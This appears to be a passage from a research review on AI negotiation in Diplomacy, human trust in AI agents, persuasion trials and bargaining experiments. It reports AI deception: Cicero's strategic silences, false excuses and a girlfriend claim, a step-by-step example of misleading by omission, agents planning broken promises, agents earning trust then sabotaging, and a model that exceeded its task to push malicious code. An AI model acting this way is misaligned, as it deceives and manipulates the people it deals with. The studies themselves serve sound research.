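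Conversation can also remove the penalty. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against what they knew was an AI, the language model GPT-5.2. Without messages, people cooperated with it in 49% of rounds. A single chat before each series of rounds raised this to 84%. When players could chat before every round, people cooperated about eight percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another human, though the difference was only marginally significant and faded in later games.

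That result shows that people will respond to what a player says even when they know it is a machine, but GPT-5.2 had a much easier setting than Cicero had in Diplomacy. Both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma do well if they keep cooperating, and GPT-5.2 nearly always began by cooperating and rarely betrayed anyone first. Diplomacy has only one winner, and a player who trusts the wrong neighbour can lose the game.

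How a machine behaves also affects whether people cooperate with it. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people exchange messages and then play a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner in each of ten rounds. The researchers gave each AI agent one of three characters. People cooperated with "fair" agents, which weighed the joint result but slightly favoured themselves, about as much as they did with humans. They cooperated less with selfish agents and with agents that always tried to help, which some people exploited. The main results were the same when the researchers didn't disclose who was a machine, so the label can't be the reason people cooperated less with the other two kinds.

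The fair agents occasionally broke promises, and people cooperated most with agents that did so a little. This doesn't show that Cicero should have lied more, because the three kinds of agent differed in much besides their promise-breaking, and the researchers didn't vary that on its own. Much as people lied to Cicero, they broke their promises to every kind of agent, including the kind they cooperated with most, more often than to humans.

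The penalty also varies with the people and the set-up. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found that Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans in two one-shot games, while people in Japan treated both alike. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, calls the penalty a recurrent finding but cites evidence that rewards and punishments can reduce it. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people contributed only slightly less to a common pot when a group member was labelled as AI. Unlike Diplomacy players, they couldn't single out the machine, because they saw only their group's total.

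People and AI can also have trouble communicating when the people haven't been told that their partner is an AI. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of players spent 50 rounds taking turns describing abstract figures for each other to identify. Two people gradually settled on shared names for the figures, and so did two copies of GPT-5, but a person and GPT-5 did not. The researchers never told participants what kind of partner they had, and even made those with an AI partner wait as if for a human, though some may still have guessed.

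The audience probably accounts for some, but not all, of Cicero's low success rate. The label alone reduced people's earnings by 18% in the bargaining game, and Cicero's success rate was 48% below the human one. These figures are on different scales, so one can't be subtracted from the other. But none of the label effects in these games came close to a 50% reduction, and Cicero coordinated less than people did even when its opponents didn't know an AI was playing.

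Data from the 24 games could narrow this down. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded every player's guesses about who was a machine, but they report persuasion only by what the sender really was. They could compare Cicero's success with players who took it for a human and with players who had identified it as a machine. That comparison would still be flawed, because a badly written message makes a player both more likely to suspect a machine and less likely to be persuaded. Randomly assigning the human and AI labels, as Godazgar and colleagues did, would avoid this problem. If humans labelled as AI persuaded players only 11% of the time, the players' reaction to the label would explain the 2024 result, whereas a rate of 21% would mean the result was due to Cicero itself.

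## What game records and players' accounts show about trust

The study of 24 games with people measured whether a message changed an order on the same turn. Trust takes longer to build or lose, and most of what we know about trust in Diplomacy comes from game records and players' recollections.

### Do players who talk more win more?

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, studied about 4,000 games between people on webDiplomacy, which also supplied Cicero's training data. They had a language model label every message for eight tactics, then compared each player's use of them with the supply centres the player gained or lost in the same year.

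| Tactic | Correlation with yearly gain | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing moves | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Building rapport | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Reasoning about past or future moves | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Sharing information about other players | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Apologising | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Complimenting | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Reassuring | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Expressing personal thoughts | 0.13 | 0.36 |

All eight tactics correlated with gains, but only weakly. Even the largest correlation, 0.24, accounts for about 6% of the variation in yearly gains. Programs that predicted outcomes from the tactics were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the more common outcome.

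Li and colleagues call discussing moves the best indicator of success, and suggest that detailed plans are hard to fake. But the ranking of tactics depends on the measure. Apologies rank first and discussing moves ranks last by Cohen's d, which presumably compares years in which a player used a tactic with years in which they didn't.

These figures can't show that talking causes gains. A player with ten units has more orders to discuss than a player with two, and a player facing elimination has little to offer anyone. A player who sees that an attack is about to succeed will also write more messages to arrange support for it. Li and colleagues partly address this by comparing eventual winners with losers who held the same number of centres. The winners still used more of the tactics at every stage. But two players with six centres each can have very different prospects, and better players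 may plan better and also write more.

The researchers also had three fairly small language models write replies at 1,000 points in these games. All three offered fewer personal thoughts and less reassurance than people did. The model furthest from human style had been trained to imitate a system built for mathematical and coding problems. Further training on 18,420 human messages, all sent while the player was gaining centres, brought the models closer to human habits, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies. Nobody tested whether the retrained models won more games or persuaded more people. Cicero is a reason for doubt, because it learned from the same site's messages and still persuaded people poorly.

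Counting compliments also doesn't show whether the player meant them. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, had already looked for signs in friendly messages between Diplomacy allies that one was about to betray the other. In 2020, Peskov and Cheng published a collection of games for studying lies, which Li and colleagues used to check their own labels. Both projects studied people, but Cicero raised the harder question of what counts as a lie when the sender is a program.

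### Did Cicero lie?

Meta's researchers thought Cicero mostly didn't backstab other players. Mike Lewis, one of them, wrote that it was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind", according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*. Some outside commentators went further. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* said that Cicero "always plays straight".

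Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, read the transcripts of the 2022 league and called Cicero "an expert liar". In their main example, Cicero was playing France and planned an invasion of the North Sea with Germany. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it planned the attack before it made the promise.

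Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement, and said it had expected Russia to attack first. In another game, a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The order of the messages doesn't prove premeditation. Cicero replans after every message, so it could have planned to attack England, then to defend it, then to attack it again. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that this is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception. The post argues that deception depends on whether Cicero's words and moves together misled another player.

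There are also explanations that involve no change of plan. In a test on 1,013 messages, Cicero's filter for messages that contradict its plan caught only 65% of the ones it should have, so the promise to England may have slipped through. The program that writes Cicero's messages can also see its conversations with all six opponents. It learned from human games, where players often tell two neighbours different stories, so it could have imitated that pattern without any plan to deceive. (Park and colleagues write that Meta trained Cicero on a "truthful" part of the data, but Bakhtin and colleagues applied that restriction to the model that labelled messages with plans. The message writer learned from the liars too.)

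We can't determine from the transcripts which explanation is right, because they record messages and orders but not the plan behind each message. Cicero's own explanations don't settle the question either. When Cicero told Russia why it had attacked, its message writer had no access to the planner's reasons, so the answer was at best a good guess.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which five language-model agents play a simple game for ten rounds. Each round, every agent privately writes down what it plans to do, announces an action to the others, and then acts. Comparing the three shows whether an agent that broke its word had planned to do so or may have just changed its mind. In the games where GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick broke their word most often, the agents had written down the deviation beforehand in more than 90% of cases. But when GPT-5.2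 broke its word in a game where one player must volunteer to accept a loss for everyone's benefit, it had planned to do so only 4.5% of the time.

The private plans are only text the models generated, and the instructions may have encouraged deception by asking separately what the agent would do and say. A mismatch also isn't always harmful. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents kept announcing they would order expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which left everyone better off. Still, a record of this kind for Cicero's game against England would be better evidence than another reading of the transcript.

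Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to pursue a goal other than the truth, without requiring the system to have intentions. Cicero probably did deceive people in this sense. The examples don't establish that it planned the deception in advance, as "premeditated" suggests. Nor do they show that Cicero was an expert liar, since Park and colleagues didn't compare its success with that of human liars. Park and colleagues say that deception helped Cicero win the game against England with more than twice the territory of the runner-up, but Cicero often won by its moves anyway.

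### How honest messages can mislead

Markus Zijlstra, who worked on Cicero, says it could mislead people without lying about its plans. In *AI Finds A Way*, Zijlstra recalls that Cicero stopped writing to players it had decided to attack or annoy. It generated honest messages about what it was going to do, but a filter rejected all of them because sending them would hurt its position. Noam Brown, another of Cicero's developers, also said that it would "strategically leave out information", according to Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans*.

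Suppose Cicero is playing England and a person is playing Germany.

1. Cicero plans to support the German fleet into Sweden and tells Germany so. This is true.
2. Russia makes Cicero a better offer, and Cicero now plans to support the Russian fleet in Sweden instead.
3. The message writer drafts honest messages about the new plan. If Germany received one, it would call off its attack and might turn on England, so Cicero doesn't send any of them.
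4. Germany asks whether the deal still stands and gets no answer.
5. Germany attacks and fails. On the next turn, Cicero apologises for not having seen the message in time.

Everything Cicero said about its moves was true when it said it, but Germany gave its orders based on a false belief. We would usually expect a person who had promised support to say that the deal was off. Cicero's honesty rule applied to the messages it sent and did not require it to correct earlier ones.

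The apology in the last step is false, because Cicero processes every message it receives. Zijlstra says Cicero often opened the next turn with something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time", presumably because people in the training data often say this after a silence. The honesty rule couldn't catch this excuse or the mention of a girlfriend, because it compares messages with planned moves and neither is about a planned move.

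The rule also largely fails to cover promises about later turns. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the planner chose moves only for the current turn. When Cicero wrote about future turns, the moves came from a model that imitates people. So when Cicero agreed to stay out of a border province for the next two years, it had no two-year plan and was saying what a person might say at that point.

Zijlstra's explanation of the silences doesn't quite match the published design. The filter for harmful messages discards at most three of eight candidates, so it couldn't have blocked all eight by itself. Other filters may have removed the rest for not resembling human messages, since people seldom announce their attacks. Zijlstra may also be remembering a different version of the system.

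According to Zijlstra, the excuse worked "surprisingly well" as long as Cicero didn't use it several times on the same player. Many players accepted the bad move as an understandable mistake and kept working with Cicero. This makes sense, because people do miss messages in such fast games.

An innocent explanation becomes less likely each time it is repeated. Suppose Germany starts out 90% sure that England is honest but busy, and thinks an honest player would miss a crucial message one time in five. It gives a 10% chance that England is a schemer, who would go silent four times in five. After one silence and apology, Germany should still be 69% confident that England is honest. After a second, this falls to 36%, and after a third to 12%. The numbers are invented, but any listener who thinks schemers go silent more often than honest players should lose confidence with each silence.

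Cicero's planner didn't account for the later effects of its messages, so it treated the third use of an excuse as no more harmful than the first. Players in the league also couldn't see one another's usernames, so they couldn't easily recognise Cicero in the next game and judge it by its past behaviour.

This kind of deception took little skill with words. The planner worked out which messages would hurt Cicero, and the apology was a stock phrase that fitted the situation. Zijlstra's account therefore fits an agent that was better at strategy than at communication. But it is one developer's recollection and doesn't include a count of how often the excuse worked.

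### Why the transcripts and the measurements seem to disagree

Cicero looks treacherous in the transcripts, yet Wongkamjan and colleagues detected broken commitments in fewer than 1% of its messages. Both can be true because Cicero sent so many messages, 5,277 in the 40 league games. If it broke commitments at the same rate per message as it did with people in 2024, it would have broken about 40, or one per game, which is enough for someone looking for striking examples to find several easily.

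The two approaches also look for different things.

| What Cicero does | Does its honesty rule apply? | Would the 2024 count include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an order for this turn, then changes its plan | Yes, when it sends the promise | Yes, if the program recognises the promise |
| Says nothing about the change | No | No, apart from the original promise |
| Agrees to a lasting alliance and later attacks | Only to this turn's moves | Usually not |
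| Gives a false excuse | No | No |

So the low rate is no evidence that Cicero rarely misled people. The transcripts show that Cicero deceived people in certain ways, but not how often, because Park and colleagues picked out examples and didn't count the promises it kept. They also didn't compare Cicero with the people in the same games, who may have broken just as many promises, as people did in 2024.

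Frequent lying might not have been good play anyway. Meta's team, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, said that the best players lie very rarely because lying destroys the trust they have built. A better test of trust would be to follow pairs of players through a game and record whether a player kept supporting Cicero after it broke a promise to them. The league's transcripts and orders should make this possible, at least where the broken promise is easy to identify.

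### Trust over repeated games

Cicero began every game with no reputation among the other players. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had agents play repeated games of Avalon so that they could build reputations. Avalon is a version of Resistance in which the spies are called evil players and everyone else is on the good team. The agents were copies of GPT-5.1. After each game they learned everyone's role and wrote notes about the other players, which they could read in later games. The study covers 188 games, including a series of 50 among the same five agents.

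The agents formed reputations and referred to them. They described one player, Bob, as "straightforward" 27 times after games in which Bob was good and never after games in which Bob was evil. But they wrote these descriptions after learning Bob's role, so this may be hindsight. In the last 30 games of the series, the two agents that had received the most praise in the agents' notes got 46% more places on mission teams than the two that had received the least.

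This looks more like a mistake than a strategic use of reputation, which is how Ellawela interprets it. The game assigned roles at random every time, so an agent's good record didn't make it less likely to be evil in the next game. One agent pointed this out in game 35, warning that relying on past games "can be a trap". The comparison also involves only two agents on each side, and a preference for certain names could have produced both the praise and the invitations.

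Memory may still have helped the good team. The evil team won 40 of 60 games with memory and 48 of 60 without it, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The study also found that evil players earned trust by letting early missions succeed, then sabotaged later ones. They did this in nine of 12 games when the model had a medium or high reasoning budget. With a low budget, they did it in 27 of 76 games from the other parts of the study and in none of the six run for direct comparison. The difference is probably real, but the higher figure comes from only 12 games. The difference suggests that more planning can make an agent better at exploiting trust even if its messages don't improve.

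Repeated play doesn't reliably make agents honest. In the restaurant game run by Shi and colleagues, groups of Claude Opus 4.6 agents all broke their word in the first round. Only 6% did so in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke theirs at least 90% of the time in all ten rounds.

An agent can become more trusted to tell the truth without becoming more cooperative. When one of the two models joined a group of the other, both learned to be honest but still didn't cooperate. At first they promised to order cheap meals and ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round they announced that they would order expensive meals, and did. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, while their earnings stayed at the level that mutual selfishness produces.

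Learning about a partner's record secondhand may encourage cooperation less than dealing with them directly. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that reputation was significantly less effective than repeated play at sustaining cooperation among language models. Giving the models more detail about a partner's past slightly reduced cooperation.

Agents can judge correctly whom to trust and still fail to use that judgment. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated 20 deals in a row. One was secretly trying to prevent any agreement, and a deal needed four of the five votes. After each negotiation, the agents scored how far they trusted one another, and they carried only these scores into the next one. By the fifth negotiation, agents based on two models gave the saboteur their lowest score in at least 82% of assessments,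 but their scores alone didn't significantly increase the number of agreements.

In one of the two settings, Grok 4.1 Fast agents reached agreement 68.5% of the time when they had instructions on how to use the scores, compared with 45.5% when they kept no scores. The same instructions with fixed or random scores brought no significant improvement, so the agents needed accurate information about whom to trust. The other model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the saboteur more accurately with its best scoring method but gained less. Some agents used their distrust to justify giving up. They reasoned that a deal would fail because the saboteur would reject it, although the four honest votes would have been enough to pass it.

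## Trials in which language models persuade people

In the 2024 Diplomacy games, Cicero's suggestions changed people's plans only 10.9% of the time, about half the human rate. In short typed conversations about politics, later language models have changed people's minds more than champion debaters did, so Cicero's weakness at persuasion isn't a general limit of AI.

### Language models against expert persuaders

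For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. Listeners were randomly paired with a person or a language model and weren't told which. The researchers measured each group's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

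| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
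| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use the AI's average across all three experiments. In the first experiment alone, the uncoached debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points.

The experts had strong incentives to do well. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which issues to argue. They earned £30 an hour plus a bonus based on how they did relative to the AI, which averaged about £8.50 per conversation. The best four also won prizes of between £250 and £1,000. The canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, earned £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes.

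No individual clearly beat the AI either. Only three of the 318 individual estimates were significantly better than the AI's, compared with about 16 expected by chance if every human persuader had been exactly as good as the AI. The individual estimates are rough because each debater held only about 18 conversations.

During the coaching, debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written at any point. After it, they wrote longer messages with more facts. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be chance (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5).

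The format favoured the AI. Nobody could paste in prepared text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Canvassers are also used to talking rather than typing. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may do better in speech or face to face, and that the result may not extend to persuaders the listener already knows and trusts.

The AI's lead is also recent. A review of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 found language models about as persuasive as people on average, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*

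### Winning by quantity

The AI replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In the second experiment, the researchers added a restricted version of the AI that wrote messages of about 55 words and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one. With these restrictions, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

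So most of the AI's advantage over experts came from writing more and faster. But the restricted AI still matched coached champions, which is much better than Cicero did. Longer conversations may have helped it a little, since they averaged 6.4 exchanges, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters. Multiplying by message length gives about 350 words per conversation for the restricted AI and 280 for the debaters.

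Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words matter because they carry more factual claims. An automated fact-checker found about 37 checkable claims per conversation with the unrestricted AI and about 12 with the restricted one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Listeners also rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they learned, but only six or seven points lower for how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation.

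The number of claims can't fully explain the results, though. Coaching raised the debaters' average by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies that they then made four or five per conversation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. If the number of claims alone decided the result, the restricted AI should have led the coached debaters by about two points, judging from the gap between the uncoached debaters and the unrestricted AI. The coached debaters seem to have persuaded people more per claim.

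The researchers assigned the limits on speed and length at random, so the experiment shows that together they reduced persuasion, but not how much each contributed. A listener who gets five long paragraphs at once has less time to think of objections, so speed may have added to persuasion in a way that has little to do with facts.

Claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners were also bad at noticing errors, since the share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated with the impression that the partner "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05). People in the 2024 Diplomacy games were similarly bad at spotting lies, but in those games the next set of orders could expose a false promise.

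In an earlier project, the UK AI Security Institute tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants. Simon (2026) describes the main findings in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Here too, models that gave more facts persuaded people better. Tailoring the arguments to the listener made little difference, and additional training aimed at persuasion mattered more than model size. Cicero was a small model that nobody had trained to persuade, so its low rate is to be expected from these results.

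### From opinions to actions

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion by donations, which cost the listener money, unlike higher ratings on a scale. Each listener received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The persuader was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

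That makes the AI more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between the two effects, 14.7 pence, is much more certain (11.3 to 18.1). The researchers had also told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, a strategy that had worked in earlier research.

In that earlier research, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), language models asked people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive the organisation's emails. A conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the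 second.

Telling the AI to give information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign a petition, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, and got signatures mainly from people who already did.

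The paper also reports no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. That finding is weaker than it sounds because it rests on only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other. With eight, even a fairly strong correlation could easily be missed. The reversed ranking of the information strategy is better evidence that changing people's minds and getting them to act are partly different tasks.

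The effects on opinion mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed listeners from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Listeners in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

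### Does this happen outside experiments?

Some commentators accept these results but still doubt that AI is an expert persuader in ordinary life. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, rates AI between the median person and the median professional. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. Linch includes building relationships, holding the public's attention and deceiving people, none of which a 14-minute chat about policy tests. Linch also objects that the canvassers were asking for fractions of a pound. AppcoUK's own figures support this objection, since it raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, or about £36.50 each.

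Simon thinks the hard part is getting people's attention. Researchers paid participants to sit through the conversation, but a campaign has to find listeners and keep them. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods, which is a limited saving. Tadepalli goes further and argues that there is no evidence of the laboratory effects outside the laboratory, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology.

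The petition experiments suggest that AI can change more than what people tell researchers. But those participants were also paid, so they may have read more attentively than people usually do. The best evidence from outside a paid survey is a covert experiment on Reddit, which Linch recounts. Researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o post replies on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Its accounts changed minds more often than about 98% of real users. The accounts hid that an AI was writing the replies and used invented identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash. The result is striking, but readers of that forum have volunteered to listen, and the invented life stories may have made the replies more persuasive.

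In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* reviewed two years of research involving more than 80,000 participants. The institute concludes that AI can outperform human experts in short text conversations. This isn't an independent assessment, because several of the institute's own researchers ran the experiments against the debaters and canvassers. The institute also lists cases of concealment and of attempts to get people to act. State-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies. In one of the institute's own tests, a model working on a cybersecurity problem went beyond its task and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The institute acknowledges that such cases don't show how effective AI influence is.

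The objection about attention matters less in Diplomacy, because players come to negotiate and need allies. If language models turn out to be weak persuaders there, something else must explain it.

### Why a policy chat is not a Diplomacy negotiation

| | Persuasion trials | The 2024 Diplomacy games |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | One conversation, typically 14 minutes or less | Up to 14 turns with the same players, ten minutes of talk on each |
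| Speaker | A stranger with no obvious stake in the answer | A rival who may gain by misleading the listener |
| Cost of believing a falsehood | Nothing, or at most £1 in the donation trial | Supply centres, perhaps the whole game |
| Check on promises | None | Everyone's orders, minutes later |
| What counts as success | A higher rating, a signature or a donation | An order that the listener hadn't planned |

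Repeated contact could help an AI or hurt it. Over 14 turns, a player can build a record of kept promises, which it can't do in a single conversation. But it can also get caught lying, as Cicero risked each time it reused the excuse about a late message.

The rivalry changes what the listener needs to know. Someone can weigh an argument about housing policy without trusting the person who makes it. But when England offers to support Germany's move into Sweden in Diplomacy, the offer is worthless if England doesn't mean it, even if the reasons for the move are excellent. This may also be why a machine label matters more in some tasks than in others. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, whereas the label reduced trust and cooperation in the games that Dvorak and colleagues ran. A reader can judge a message by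 its argument, but a player's decision to trust or cooperate depends on what the partner will do.

Writing more would probably help less in Diplomacy. The AI's lead over people was larger with listeners who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than with those who knew more (5.4), and Diplomacy players can all see the board. They also have limited time to read. At 240 words a minute, reading one 294-word message from each of six other players would take more than seven of the ten minutes available. A player who received several messages that long every turn might stop reading them.

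The measures of success differ too, so none of the trials' figures can be compared directly with Cicero's 10.9%. The petition results may come closest. An ally who hadn't thought of a useful move resembles a supporter who hadn't yet signed, and language models are good at getting such people to act. Persuading a player to abandon a plan they prefer is more like converting an opponent. The AI did well at changing opponents' opinions, as 48% of the listeners who began opposed to a policy ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. But the signatures came mainly from people who already agreed.

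The trials show that AI can persuade people, which suggests that Cicero's weakness is specific to Cicero and its setting. Language models often bargain poorly, but the trials didn't test the models' strategic skill. They therefore can't show that a model can be strong at persuasion and weak at strategy, which is the other half of a double dissociation.

### What people will stake on an AI's word

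People risk nothing by rating how trustworthy an AI seems, so economists prefer to measure trust by what someone risks on a partner. Anwar and Georgalos did this by running a repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2, and the game's payoffs show how much trust cooperation required.

In each round, both players got 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, so a series lasted five rounds on average. Suppose a person is choosing between two strategies, cooperating until betrayed or always defecting, and thinks the AI will use one of the same two.

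| | AI cooperates until betrayed | AI always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Person cooperates until betrayed | 150 | 68 |
| Person always defects | 105 | 85 |

Cooperating risks 17 points to gain 45, so it raises the person's expected score if they think the chance that the AI is the cooperative kind is above 17/62, or about 27%. That requires only modest trust, yet people who couldn't talk to the AI cooperated in only about half of the rounds.

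A single chat raised cooperation sharply, probably because GPT-5.2 was predictable and followed the rules it announced. When people could chat before every round, the most common strategy with a human partner was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. The most common strategy with the AI was unconditional cooperation, which fitted 40% of people, compared with 15% of those with a human partner. This difference may reflect greater trust in the AI, but Anwar and Georgalos warn that the two strategies are hard to tell apart when almost nobody defects.

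A person who defects against an AI may trust it to cooperate and be taking advantage of it, so a low rate of cooperation doesn't always mean distrust. In earlier research, people expected a machine to cooperate as much as a human would, but they cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it.

The trust game avoids this problem, because the person moves first and has no way to exploit the AI. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) used a version in which people started with 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number of them to an AI. The researchers tripled whatever people sent, and the AI decided how much to return. People gained from sending points only if the AI returned more than a third of what it received. The researchers warned people that the AI would try to maximise its own points, so anyone who sent points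 was trusting it despite a stated conflict of interest. A more humanlike design made people see the AI as more human, but its effects on trust differed around the world.

A single round like this measures how much people already trust an AI, not how much trust it can build. GPT-5.2 had several rounds to build trust, but it rarely defected first, so its games hardly tested that trust. A game closer to Diplomacy would let people choose how much to risk on each turn, and would sometimes let the AI gain a lot by breaking its word. Researchers could then see whether people risked more on the AI as the game went on, and whether it could regain their trust after betraying them.

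## Bargaining experiments: knowing the other side without using it

Unlike the persuasion trials, bargaining experiments also test strategy, because a negotiator has to work out what the other side wants and then get something in return for it. In two sets of experiments from 2026, models often understood the other player accurately but failed to profit from it. This looks like the reverse of Cicero's pattern, but results for other models make the comparison doubtful.

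### A car sale with the other side's wish list

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a language model negotiate the sale of a car. A deal covered ten terms, including the price, the model, the delivery date, the warranty and the allowance for the buyer's old car. Each agent had private, randomly drawn weights for these terms, and a deal's value to the agent was the weighted sum. The researchers rescaled this value so that 0 meant walking away and 1 meant the agent's ideal deal.

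They then varied who saw a ranked summary of the other side's priorities, with 100 negotiations for each version. The main model was Qwen3-235B.

| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Joint welfare | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
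| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Knowing the other side's priorities made deals slightly better for the pair, but it didn't reliably help the side that knew. Buyers who knew the seller's priorities scored about the same as buyers who didn't. When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer scored higher by about three standard errors. The seller scored lower, though that difference could be due to chance. When the experiment was repeated with DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller raised the buyer's score by almost exactly the same amount.

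These scores evidently leave out failed negotiations, since 13 zeros in 100 trials would make the standard errors larger than the published ones. If failures count as zero, the buyer no longer gains when the Qwen seller is informed (0.57 without the information, 0.56 with it), and the seller's score drops further, from 0.39 to 0.31. The seller gained nothing from the information under either way of scoring. The extra failures may be chance, because two runs of the same uninformed set-up ended without a deal in 13% and 5% of trials.

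The sellers' problem wasn't a lack of knowledge. The models write out their reasoning before each offer, and the researchers used a language model to extract what each agent thought the other wanted. Informed buyers' accuracy about the seller's five main priorities passed 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, and informed sellers were also much more accurate than uninformed ones. The informed agents had a list to read from, which makes their accuracy less impressive. But agents without a list also did better than chance, so the models can infer some preferences from conversation alone.

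The informed agents were even told how to use the list. They were to demand something in exchange for whatever the other side needed most, and never to give it away for free.

### Concessions that buy nothing

Cosentino and colleagues used two measures to find out what the agents did with their knowledge. Both compare an agent's new offer with its previous one, with each term rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The first is the concession toward the partner:

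*c* = sum of max(0, *d* × Δ)

The sum covers every term that the agent identifies in its reasoning as important to the partner. Δ is the change in the offered value. *d* is +1 if the agent thinks the partner wants more of the term and −1 if it thinks the partner wants less. The second measure, the agent's own gain, is the average change in the terms that matter most to the agent, counted as positive when a term moves the way the agent wants.

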